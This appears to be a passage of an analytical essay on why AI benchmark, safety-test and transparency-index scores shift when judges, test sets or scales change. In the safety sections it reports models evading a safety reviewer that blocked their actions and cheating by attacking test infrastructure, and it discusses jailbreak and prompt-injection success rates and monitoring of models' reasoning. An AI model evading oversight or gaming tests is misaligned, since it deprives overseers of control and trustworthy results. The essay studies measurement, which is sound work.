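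A panel of judges from several developers spreads the bias without removing it. Suppose each judge adds 6 points to models from its own developer, and each member of a three-judge panel grades a third of the answers. The table shows how many points a model from each developer gains:

| Judges come from | Model from A | Model from B | Model from C | Model from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | +6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
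| A, A and B | +4 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| A, B and D | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

Replacing developer C's judge with developer D's moves D's model from 2 points behind C's model to 2 points ahead of it. A model from a developer with no judge on the panel is always behind.

Artificial Analysis uses three-judge panels for AA-Briefcase to reduce judges' bias toward models from their own developers. All the judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so any remaining bias would disadvantage other developers, including the Chinese developers of the leading open models. A 2-point bias in the AA-Briefcase score would change the index by only 0.3 points.

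### Keeping the standard fixed

AA-Briefcase grades much of each submission against a list of pass-or-fail checks and always assigns a given check to the same judge. Otherwise, a strict judge could grade one model on a check while a lenient judge graded another model on it. This rule makes scores comparable between models under one panel of judges, but not across a change of panel.

Larger panels of judges help only if their members make different mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. Taking the majority of five verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it kept making the same errors. Panels that mixed different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

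*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several languages and cultures, adds a tie-breaking model when its main judges disagree, and human experts then review the contested answers. This review misses errors that the main judges share.

The most direct safeguard is to store every answer and have the new judge regrade all of them. This works even for models that are no longer available, since regrading requires only their stored answers. Apart from random variation, any difference between the old and new grades is then due to the change of judge.

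If regrading everything is too expensive, a fixed sample graded by people can serve as a reference. The publisher has each judge grade the sample, then corrects all of that judge's scores by the difference between its average and the human average. In Sunkavalli's data, the switch from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have looked like a 133-point decline in students' writing. Correcting both judges with 100 human-graded essays reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average, and to within about 13 points in 95% of trials. The correction fixes averages much better than individual scores. Across all judges, the typical error on a single essay fell only from 191 points to 160.

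Detecting a shift takes fewer essays than correcting one. Regrading 20 essays was usually enough to reveal four of the five version changes, while the 19-point shift between the Opus models required about 100. The sample also has to resemble what the judge will grade. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a specially built sample, but by only 0.11 on the wider pool, where the difference could have been chance.

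### When the new judge is right

A publisher can reasonably reply that a better judge corrects old mistakes, which keeping the old judge for continuity would preserve. The new scores may then be more accurate, but a rise caused by changing the judge still isn't progress by the models. The publisher also has to show that the new judge is better, because newer models don't always judge more accurately. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges in two model families, and only two showed a reliable gain.

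A report can test the claim by having people grade the answers on which the judges disagree. Suppose the old judge passes 600 of 1,000 stored answers and the new one passes 630, accepting 50 that the old one rejected and rejecting 20 that the old one accepted. Reviewers grade those 70 answers without seeing either verdict. If they accept 50, the same number as the new judge, the whole 3-point rise is a correction. If they accept 35, halfway between the old judge's 20 and the new judge's 50, only 1.5 points are a correction, and the other 1.5 arise because the new judge is too lenient. The reviewers should also check a sample of the other 930 answers, since both judges could be wrong about those.

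This test works best when answers are clearly right or wrong. Safety ratings also depend on who the raters are. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that a rater pool without enough cultural variety would label about 10% of the items in their datasets safe even though people from some cultures would consider them unsafe. If a safety score falls because those people were added to the pool, the drop may be justified. To compare models across the change, the publisher would need the wider pool to rate the older models' answers too.

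## Safety scores and safety indices whose contents change

Safety tests are meant to find where models fail, so evaluators rewrite them whenever users or attackers discover a new kind of failure. A safer model can then score lower because the test is harder. In the earlier example, the safety score fell by 5.7 points even though the model had improved on both easy and hard prompts.

Removing a hazard category can raise a model's average safety score. A model that scores 98%, 97%, 97%, 96% and 62% in five equally weighted categories averages 90%. Without the last category, it averages 97%.

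### OpenAI's harder tests

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. During 2025, OpenAI moved from its standard test of disallowed content to a new test, Production Benchmarks, because recent models scored close to the maximum on the old one. The new prompts resemble difficult conversations from real use, and OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly. The score is the share of responses that don't break OpenAI's safety policies.

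OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows a sound way to introduce new safety tests. OpenAI ran its new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, on both the August and October 2025 versions of the same model, so readers could see the effect of the update without a score from an older test.

Scores on these benchmarks don't show how often users get unsafe answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also includes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each rewrote the last reply in real conversations. The share of replies that broke the mental-health policy was roughly 40% lower for Sol, at about 0.02% compared with 0.03% for GPT-5.5. On the benchmark of long, adversarial mental-health conversations, Sol's rate was one-twentieth of GPT-5.5's, at 0.9% compared with 18.0%. For sexual content, Sol did slightly better on the benchmark, but the simulation predicted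 a rise in violations from 0.05% to 0.07%.

### The same model in successive system cards

OpenAI's cards list earlier models next to the new one, so the same model appears in several cards. Its score often differs from card to card, even on tests with the same name. The table compares the cards for GPT-5.4 (March 2026), GPT-5.5 (April) and GPT-5.6 (July). Higher scores are better.

| Test | Model | Earlier score | Later score |
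|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.1 | 83.7% (March) | 99.0% (April) |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 | 92.3% (March) | 99.3% (April) |
| Hate | GPT-5.2 | 97.9% (March) | 92.7% (April) |
| Sexual content involving minors | GPT-5.2 | 99.1% (March) | 94.8% (April) |
| HealthBench (health advice) | GPT-5.4 | 62.6% (March) | 54.0% (April) |
| Long mental-health conversations | GPT-5.5 | 98.1% (April) | 82.0% (July) |
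| Attacks through connected services | GPT-5.5 | 96.3% (April) | 100% (July) |

Some of these differences change the conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported a significant improvement on non-violent wrongdoing, from 92.3% for GPT-5.2 to 100% for GPT-5.4. With the April figure for GPT-5.2, the improvement shrinks from 7.7 points to 0.7. On sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% in both cards, but it was 2.5 points behind GPT-5.2 in March and 1.8 points ahead in April.

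HealthBench shows why rerunning old models matters. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company updated the test's code, began adjusting scores for answer length and recomputed the earlier models' results. GPT-5.5 scored 56.5 on the new basis, 2.5 points above GPT-5.4. Had OpenAI left GPT-5.4 at its March score of 62.6, the newer model would have appeared 6.1 points worse. (GPT-5.4's answers were also about a third shorter in the April results, so the code and the length adjustment may not be the only changes.)

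The July card is harder to interpret. GPT-5.5's scores changed on 10 of the 11 tests of disallowed content and long conversations, while all 33 scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 matched April's to three decimal places. Repeated runs of a language model usually vary a little, so OpenAI probably copied those 33 scores from April's card. Copying would also explain why the three older models' hate scores stayed the same in July, even though OpenAI had expanded that category to include harassment.

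GPT-5.5's mental health score fell from 98.1% in April to 82.0% in July, and OpenAI gives no reason. If the test or its grader changed, only GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models are comparable in that row. If OpenAI tested a later version of GPT-5.5, the model itself may have become less safe after launch, which would be a within change and more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured improvement also depends on the baseline, since its 99.1% is 17 points above GPT-5.5's July score but only one point above its April score.

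OpenAI's warnings have become clearer. In March and April, the company noted only that scores for earlier models came from the latest versions of those models and might "vary slightly" from those published at launch. Since July, it has added that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare results in a card's tables with scores published elsewhere.

Test settings can also change. For *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings because most people use those. It also compared the new models with a different set of predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on long self-harm conversations, up from 85.6% in July, but both the model and the test settings had changed, so the rise can't be attributed to the model alone.

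Anthropic also added harder refusal tests in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), because recent models scored close to 100% on the standard ones. It has revised its automated audit between releases as well. In this audit, one model plays users and sets up situations while another grades the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic's cards chart earlier Claude models beside the new one, so readers can compare models within a card, but comparing figures across cards would mix changes in the audit with changes in the models.

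### Dropping the tests that showed a decline

OpenAI also measures how well a second model can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The March card covered 13 such evaluations. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-5 on the group that tests for misaligned behaviour by agents, and worse on impossible tasks. In April, OpenAI revised this part of the card, using a different method to filter out noisy cases, and both findings reversed.

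In the revised card, OpenAI reported substantial declines in two areas and traced them to two evaluations, Anti-Scheming and Memory. It decided to drop both until it had better versions. It dropped Anti-Scheming because the monitor reading the tested model's reasoning checked for suspicious behaviour in general, while the answer grader checked for one particular failure. It dropped Memory because the monitor often correctly detected that the tested model had used a hint, but the grader found no effect on the final answer, so the correct detection counted as a false alarm.

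Removing faulty tests is reasonable, and OpenAI announced the removal, but the two tests it removed were also the ones on which the latest model had got worse. In April, OpenAI described GPT-5.5's average on the remaining evaluations as comparable to that of the other GPT-5 models. The comparison is fair if the older models' averages leave out the same two tests. It doesn't show that the decline in March came entirely from faulty grading, and OpenAI could not fully rule out a real problem in Memory.

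Removing a category can lower a model's average score. In April, OpenAI also dropped two categories from its image tests because other tests covered them. GPT-5.4 had scored 100% on both, so its average across the image categories fell from 99.5% to 99.3%.

### Which attacks are in the set

Some kinds of attack work far more often than others, so an average attack success rate depends on the mix of attacks tested. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives separate failure rates for two kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the user gives the instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect ones, where a webpage, email or file contains them. A test with 90% direct attacks would give an overall rate of 0.4%, and one with 90% indirect attacks would give 3.4%.

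The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the number of attempts. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 1 − 0.98^15 ≈ 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. Two reports on the same model can therefore give very different rates without contradicting each other.

A test can also favour a new model because its attacks target older ones. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company used attacker models to write jailbreaks, prompts that try to get past a model's refusal training, and told them to aim at earlier GPT models. The scores show how often each model refused:

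| Attack category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI points out that older models should be expected to score low on such a set. The effect resembles keeping only the questions that earlier models failed. The gap between Sol and Astra is due partly to better training and partly to which models the attackers were trying to beat.

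The mix of categories also affects the size of the gap. With the five categories weighted equally, Sol refused an average of 29% of attacks and Astra 96%, a gap of 67 points. Without the cyber category, Sol's average falls to 21.5% and Astra's rises to 97.1%, widening the gap to almost 76 points. In a separate post, OpenAI quoted the figures for cyber, the category with the smallest gap.

Astra is also more robust than Sol on other attack sets, but the size of the improvement varies. On OpenAI's own indirect prompt injections, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, a factor of 18. On 1,810 attacks selected by the security firm Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three.

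Small revisions to a test can also change a result when the model stays the same. Less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI updated several of its alignment tests. On one, which measures how often a model tries to get around a safety reviewer that has blocked its action, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 5% to 7.3%. On another, where a model can cheat by attacking the test's infrastructure, Sol's rate rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. OpenAI ran both Sol and Astra on the old and new versions, and Astra made no such attempts on either.

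### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Indices that grade companies have the same problem, with companies and indicators in place of models and prompts. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, awards a point for each of 100 indicators of what a developer discloses, such as the sources of its training data. Its average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Six companies appear in all three rounds:

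| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies graded | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 100, revised |
| Average of all companies | 37.0 | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

For the six, the rise in 2024 was 18 points instead of 21, and the fall in 2025 was 11 points instead of 17. Changes in the list therefore exaggerated both movements.

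For the last two rounds, the matched group grows to nine companies, because IBM, Writer and Mistral also appear in both. The group's average fell by only 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2. The remaining 11 points of the overall fall come from the change in companies. The five that left after 2024, including the open-source project BigCode, had averaged 62.6, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

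Even the 6-point fall combines any decline in transparency with the effect of the 2025 indicators, which the researchers made more demanding. Separating the two would require scoring the companies' 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators. The researchers used the same indicators in 2023 and 2024 but gathered evidence differently. They searched for public information themselves in 2023 and asked companies to submit reports in 2024. Some of the rise between those years could therefore come from information that was already public in 2023 but that the researchers hadn't found.

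Rankings within a round are more reliable because every company is scored on the same indicators. Among the six companies, Meta fell from first place in 2023 to last in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first. The new indicators could still have suited some companies better than others.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. It converts the grades to points, with a C worth 2.0. In its first three editions, new companies held the average down:

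| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Average of all | Average of the original six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 1.40 | 1.57 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 1.56 | 1.74 |

The six original companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Zhipu AI) gained an average of 0.49 points over the year, while the overall average rose by only 0.30. DeepSeek joined in the second edition with a score of 0.37, and Alibaba joined in the third with 0.98.

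The larger gain still doesn't establish that safety improved, because both the indicators and the reviewers changed between editions, and grading relies on the reviewers' judgement. Zhipu's score fell from 1.11 to 0.62 and then rose to 1.12 within a year. Its practices may have changed that much, but the changes in reviewers and indicators could also have produced the swing. The institute could test this by having the current reviewers grade the older evidence.

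### Counting incidents

Incident counts depend on how much harm occurs and on how much of it people report. If 1,000 incidents happen every year and the share that reaches a database rises from 15% to 23%, the count goes from 150 to 230, an increase of 53% with no additional harm.

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents from 2024 in the AI Incident Database, a widely quoted increase of 56% from the year before. The total alone doesn't show why the count rose. The database relies on submissions and published reports, so the count can grow when journalists take more interest in AI or volunteers have more time to search. More people were also using AI, which can increase total harm even if each use is as safe as before.

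The OECD runs a similar monitor that finds incidents automatically in news articles. It acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents worldwide. Changing the news sources or the software that classifies the articles could also alter the count.

A new legal duty to report incidents can suddenly raise their count. In 2021, the US road safety agency NHTSA began requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and driver assistance. The agency warns that the figures aren't adjusted for distance driven, that several companies may report the same crash, and that manufacturers whose cars send back data learn of more crashes than others. A company with better monitoring can therefore look more dangerous. In June 2025, NHTSA narrowed the reporting rules, which tends to lower the count even if the number of crashes stays the same.

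Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has similarly required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. A rise in official reports after such a rule takes effect would partly reflect compliance with the rule. Death counts are somewhat steadier than counts of all incidents because deaths were more likely to be reported before the rule, though someone still has to establish that AI played a part.

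### Why a fixed safety test can mislead

Scores from an unchanged safety test can be falsely reassuring, which is a reason to renew the test. In March 2026, OpenAI tested models on prompt injections in function calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. GPT-5.1 blocked 100% of the attacks and GPT-5.4 blocked 97.8%. By July, OpenAI was using stronger attacks on searches and function calls. GPT-5.1 blocked 42.3% of these and GPT-5.4 blocked 69.7%.

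The older test missed a serious weakness and ranked the two models in the wrong order on resistance to stronger attacks. Its attacks also came from the same collection that OpenAI used for training, so a high score was weak evidence of resistance to unfamiliar ones. Keeping that test for continuity would have made scores comparable over time but given a poor picture of the risk.

For a developer deciding whether to release a model, finding a new weakness matters more than keeping scores comparable over time. Attackers will use whatever works now, and a model's refusal rate on last year's attacks is a weak guide to how it will handle current ones. Updating the attacks was probably worth the loss of comparability here, which was only partial because OpenAI also ran the older models on the new attacks.

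The argument is weaker when a developer chooses which of its own tests to replace and doesn't rerun its older models. Readers then have to trust that the developer removed a test because it was stale or faulty, not because the results were embarrassing. Retired tests can also still show whether old failures have returned. OpenAI, for example, tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds while its automated attackers searched for new ones.

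## Putting old and new scores on one scale

A publisher that updates its tests can still keep a long record if it can convert old and new scores to a common scale. The simplest method comes from price statistics, and the more demanding ones come from education.

### Chain-linking

When statisticians replace the goods in a consumer price index, they price the old and new baskets in the same month. If the old basket costs 120 and the new one 150, they multiply later prices of the new basket by 0.8, so the index doesn't jump. Applying this method, called chain-linking, to AI scores means multiplying the new scores by the ratio of old to new scores for models that have both.

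Chain-linking assumes that the new tests lower every score by the same proportion. In the June 2026 revision of the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-5.5 went from 60 to 55, a ratio of 0.92, while Kimi K2.6 went from 54 to 43, a ratio of 0.80. Kimi K3 later scored 57 on the new version. Dividing by GPT-5.5's ratio converts that score to 62 on the old scale, while dividing by Kimi K2.6's ratio converts it to 72. The 10-point difference is as large as the entire rise in the top score while the old version was in use.

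Errors also compound from one link to the next. The index changed its tests eight times between February 2025 and November 2026, and a 3% error in the same direction at each change would produce a total error of 27%.

A straight line is more flexible than a ratio. The line "new = 2 × old − 65" fits both GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 exactly, but it predicts 39 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 44. No curve that keeps models in order can fit both Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because Kimi K2.6 was ahead before the revision and behind afterwards.

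### Shared questions and shared models

Examiners have long had to compare students who sat different exams. Their solution, called test equating, is to repeat some questions, known as anchors, across exams. The blogger datamager gives the example of the SAT, which changes its questions every year but repeats a small set of them to keep scores comparable.

Suppose last year's students averaged 60% on their exam and 70% on the anchors. This year's students average 50% on a new exam and also 70% on the anchors. The two groups are equally able, so the new exam is 10 points harder, and the examiners add 10 points to every score on it.

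Leaked anchors make every student's adjusted score wrong. If some of this year's students had seen the anchors, the group might average 78% on them. Assuming that a point on the anchors is worth a point on the exam, the examiners would conclude that the students were 8 points better and the exam 18 points harder. They would add 18 points to every score, giving even students who had never seen the leaked questions 8 points too many.

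An anchor can also drift, meaning that its difficulty changes for some other reason. A question about an election in 2025 is nearly impossible for a model whose training data end in 2024 and easy for a later one. Examiners can look for anchors that have become easier or harder relative to the others and drop them. This doesn't work if all the anchors leak together, because none of them stands out.

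AI benchmarks often leak into training data, so datamager uses old models as anchors instead of old questions. A model with frozen weights can't learn the new questions, so its score on a new test shows how hard the test is. This works only if the old model is still available and the tester runs it with the same settings as before.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together. It deals with a basic weakness of raw averages, which, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out, depend on both the system and the benchmark. The usual formula is

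expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *α* is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Solving for ability gives

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

for a model that scores *p*. In education, each item is usually a single question and *p* is the chance of a correct answer, but the same formula can describe the score on a whole benchmark.

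In this invented example, the old test has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Models P and Q have scores on both tests, and model R has a score only on the new one.

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 27% | 150 |
| Q | 50% | 12% | 140 |
| R | – | 50% | 160 |

The old test gives the abilities of P and Q. For P, ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1, so its ability is 140 + 1 / 0.1 = 150. Q scored 50%, so its ability equals the test's difficulty, 140.

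On the new test, the same logarithm is −1 for P and −2 for Q. A 10-point difference in ability therefore changes the logarithm by 1, which makes the slope 0.1 again. P is 10 points below the new test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 160. P's raw score has fallen by 46 percentage points, but its estimated ability is still 150. R is 10 points stronger than P, even though R's 50% on the new test is lower than P's 73% on the old one.

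Two shared models are just enough to find the new test's two unknowns, so they can't show whether the formula fits. A third shared model would provide a check.

The ratio of new to old scores is 0.37 for P and 0.24 for Q, so chain-linking fails in this example even though the formula fits perfectly. Unequal ratios, such as those of GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, therefore don't prove that the new tests favour one model over another.

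IRT also handles missing results better than simple averages do. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated benchmarks with incomplete data and found that simple averages were least accurate when many scores were missing and the tests varied widely in difficulty. IRT did better in those cases, but it still needs to be tested on real data of this kind.

The formula treats every result as independent evidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this assumption doubtful for some AI benchmarks. If ten questions are about the same passage, a model may fail all ten because it misread the passage. Counting them as ten independent failures makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

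### Fixing the origin and the unit

As with Bradley-Terry ratings, the publisher has to choose an origin and a unit. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all predicted scores the same, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes.

Ho and colleagues fixed their original scale by setting the difficulty of the benchmark WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI, the research group where most of them work, now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These models scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 current points.

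As on Arena, changing the anchor can shift every rating. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis anchored its GDPval-AA ratings to human experts at 1000 points. In September, it switched the anchor to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

The zero on Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call a model at 150 "15% more capable" than one at 130. Differences are more meaningful. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain is in theory equally impressive at any level.

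*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that such a scale has a natural unit. Progress looks like a gently rising straight line on Epoch's scale, while METR's time horizons, measured in hours, rise sharply. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. Points on an IRT scale are equal steps only if the logistic curve is the right one. That is hard to establish from the data, because Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well.

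### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known scale of this kind for AI. It developed from a method by Ho and colleagues, whose 1,324 scores filled only 19% of their table of models and benchmarks. By August 2026 the index covered more than 50 benchmarks, according to datamager.

Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. It leaves out arena-style ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. According to its *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating.

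Ho and colleagues looked for the single set of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the recorded scores. Epoch now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each. Epoch publishes the average of that range as the model's score, with a 90% interval. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't build a steady trend into the results.

A benchmark's slope determines how well it distinguishes models at a given capability level. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 more sharply, while WeirdML distinguishes models over a wider range.

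A saturated benchmark can stay in the index. It still helps to place older models, even though it no longer helps to separate the newest ones, and it doesn't hold down the top score the way it would in an average.

In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score at 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with an interval of 159.0 to 164.9, so the two intervals mostly overlap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because their scores are fixed, so the other models' intervals describe their positions relative to those two.

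### What refitting does to past scores

Epoch fits all the data together, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. The table compares September's scores with those that Epoch AI published in December 2025:

| Model | December 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 147.5 | −1.2 |
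| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 | +4.5 |

GPT-5.2 moved from 2 points behind Gemini 3 Pro to slightly ahead of it. Three years after its release, LLaMA-7B's score rose by as much as the frontier rises in about four months. Some of these changes come from new test results, and some may come from the December analysis, which included sparse data on models from before 2023.

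These shifts are much smaller than those caused by replacing tests in an average, and they are usually corrections. Even so, all the scores in a comparison should come from the same fit.

In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's September trend had predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. The new record is at the top of that range, but here too, part of the difference could be due to refitting.

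### The Progress Index and a replay with frozen scores

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index in October 2026 for charts over time. The firm's *AI Trends* describes it as an IRT estimate of general capability across the firm's evaluations. The Intelligence Index remains the firm's ranking of current models.

The firm runs its own tests under uniform conditions, so the Progress Index shouldn't be affected by developers reporting only their best results. However, its charts show each model at whichever effort setting scored highest. This reintroduces the winner's curse, particularly for today's models, which more often have several settings.

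Two months earlier, datamager had built a similar index from the same firm's data. The old leaderboards were no longer on the firm's website, so datamager recovered them from the Internet Archive and replayed four eras of the index. The scale puts GPT-4 Turbo at 530, o1 (released in December 2024) at 1200, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model of August 2026, at 1900.

Unlike Epoch, datamager freezes a model's score once it is published. When a new benchmark arrives, the frozen scores help determine its difficulty, and only new models get new scores. Adding benchmarks therefore left old scores unchanged, while one of the firm's own revisions had changed its published scores by 30% on average.

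The zero follows from the rule, so it isn't evidence that the scores are right. Measuring the old models again on a new set of benchmarks was a better test, and the results stayed within 1%. But if data from the same models had been used to set the difficulty of those benchmarks, some of this agreement was due to that overlap.

An early mistake stays in the record, as it does with the frozen AA-Briefcase ratings. Here it also affects the calibration of later tests, and refitting would avoid that effect.

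The replay and the ECI also give different gaps between some models. In the replay, Kimi K3 was 54 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which is five to nine weeks of progress at the two rates datamager uses for projections. On the ECI, it was 3.7 points behind, or about 14 weeks at Epoch's rate. A common scale makes scores comparable over time, but they still depend on which tests the publisher chose.

### One ability or several

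All these indices rest on assumptions that can fail, and each failure would leave a different trace:

| What goes wrong | How it would show in a trend |
|---|---|
| Models have several separate abilities | The line bends when the mix of benchmarks changes, and trends differ between subjects |
| Too few models have taken both old and new tests | All later models shift up or down together |
| Old questions become easier, for example through leaks | The line gets too steep, and new models do better on old public tests than on new private ones |
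| Developers report only good results | Models start too high and fall as independent results arrive |

As with time horizons, only an error that grows or shrinks over time changes the measured speed of progress.

A single ability explains most, but not all, of the differences in the data. Ho and colleagues found that the formula's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves recognising places from images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Adding more programming tests would therefore raise Claude models' overall scores relative to those of Gemini models.

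Even splitting an existing benchmark can change the index, although every answer stays the same. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one into two parts of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight. Using results for individual questions would avoid this, but only total scores are published for many benchmarks.

Safety is less suited to a single scale. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three main factors: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A model could become more truthful while refusing less, and a single safety score would hide both changes.

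### Too few shared models

Newer benchmarks usually have the weakest links to the rest of the data. Few models do well on them, so most of their scores are near zero, where small differences have a large effect on ratings. With a slope of 0.1, going from 1% to 2% is worth 7 points, as much as going from 50% to 67%. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The first model to do well on such a benchmark could then be rated too high until more results come in. Epoch's requirement of four scores between 10% and 90% reduces the problem.

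Testing old models on new benchmarks strengthens the links, and IRT can reduce the number of questions this requires. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen based on the previous answers, were enough to estimate the full score on several safety benchmarks.

The overall rate of progress doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. Ho and colleagues refitted the data 100 times, removing benchmarks at random each time. The median rate was 0.54 of their units a year, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.

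### Changing difficulty and selective reporting

Training to the test makes benchmarks easier for newer models. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train this way more aggressively, in which case the ECI would understate the gap between open and closed models.

Ho and colleagues tested for such training and for selective reporting together. They compared nine recent benchmarks that large developers had used in their own announcements with ten that no large developer had used that way. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher, or about 3 ECI points, on the benchmarks used in announcements. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced similar gaps, so the difference could be due to chance. With only 19 benchmarks, though, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

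Selective reporting should also make new models lose points as independent results arrive. Seven models from November and December 2025 appear in both Epoch tables compared above. Three lost points by September and four gained, with an average change of +0.2. The sample is small, but it shows no sign of inflated scores at launch.

### Has progress accelerated since 2024?

Three analyses on this kind of scale found that progress had roughly doubled in speed:

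| Analysis | Slower rate | Faster rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, before and after April 2024 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI (December 2025), before and after April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI (September 2026), non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.2 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first came out in September 2024. The three results share most of their data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

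Each estimate is also uncertain. In the December analysis, the 90% interval for the ratio was 1.3 to 3.1, and the change could have happened any time from March 2023 to August 2024. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data with steady progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

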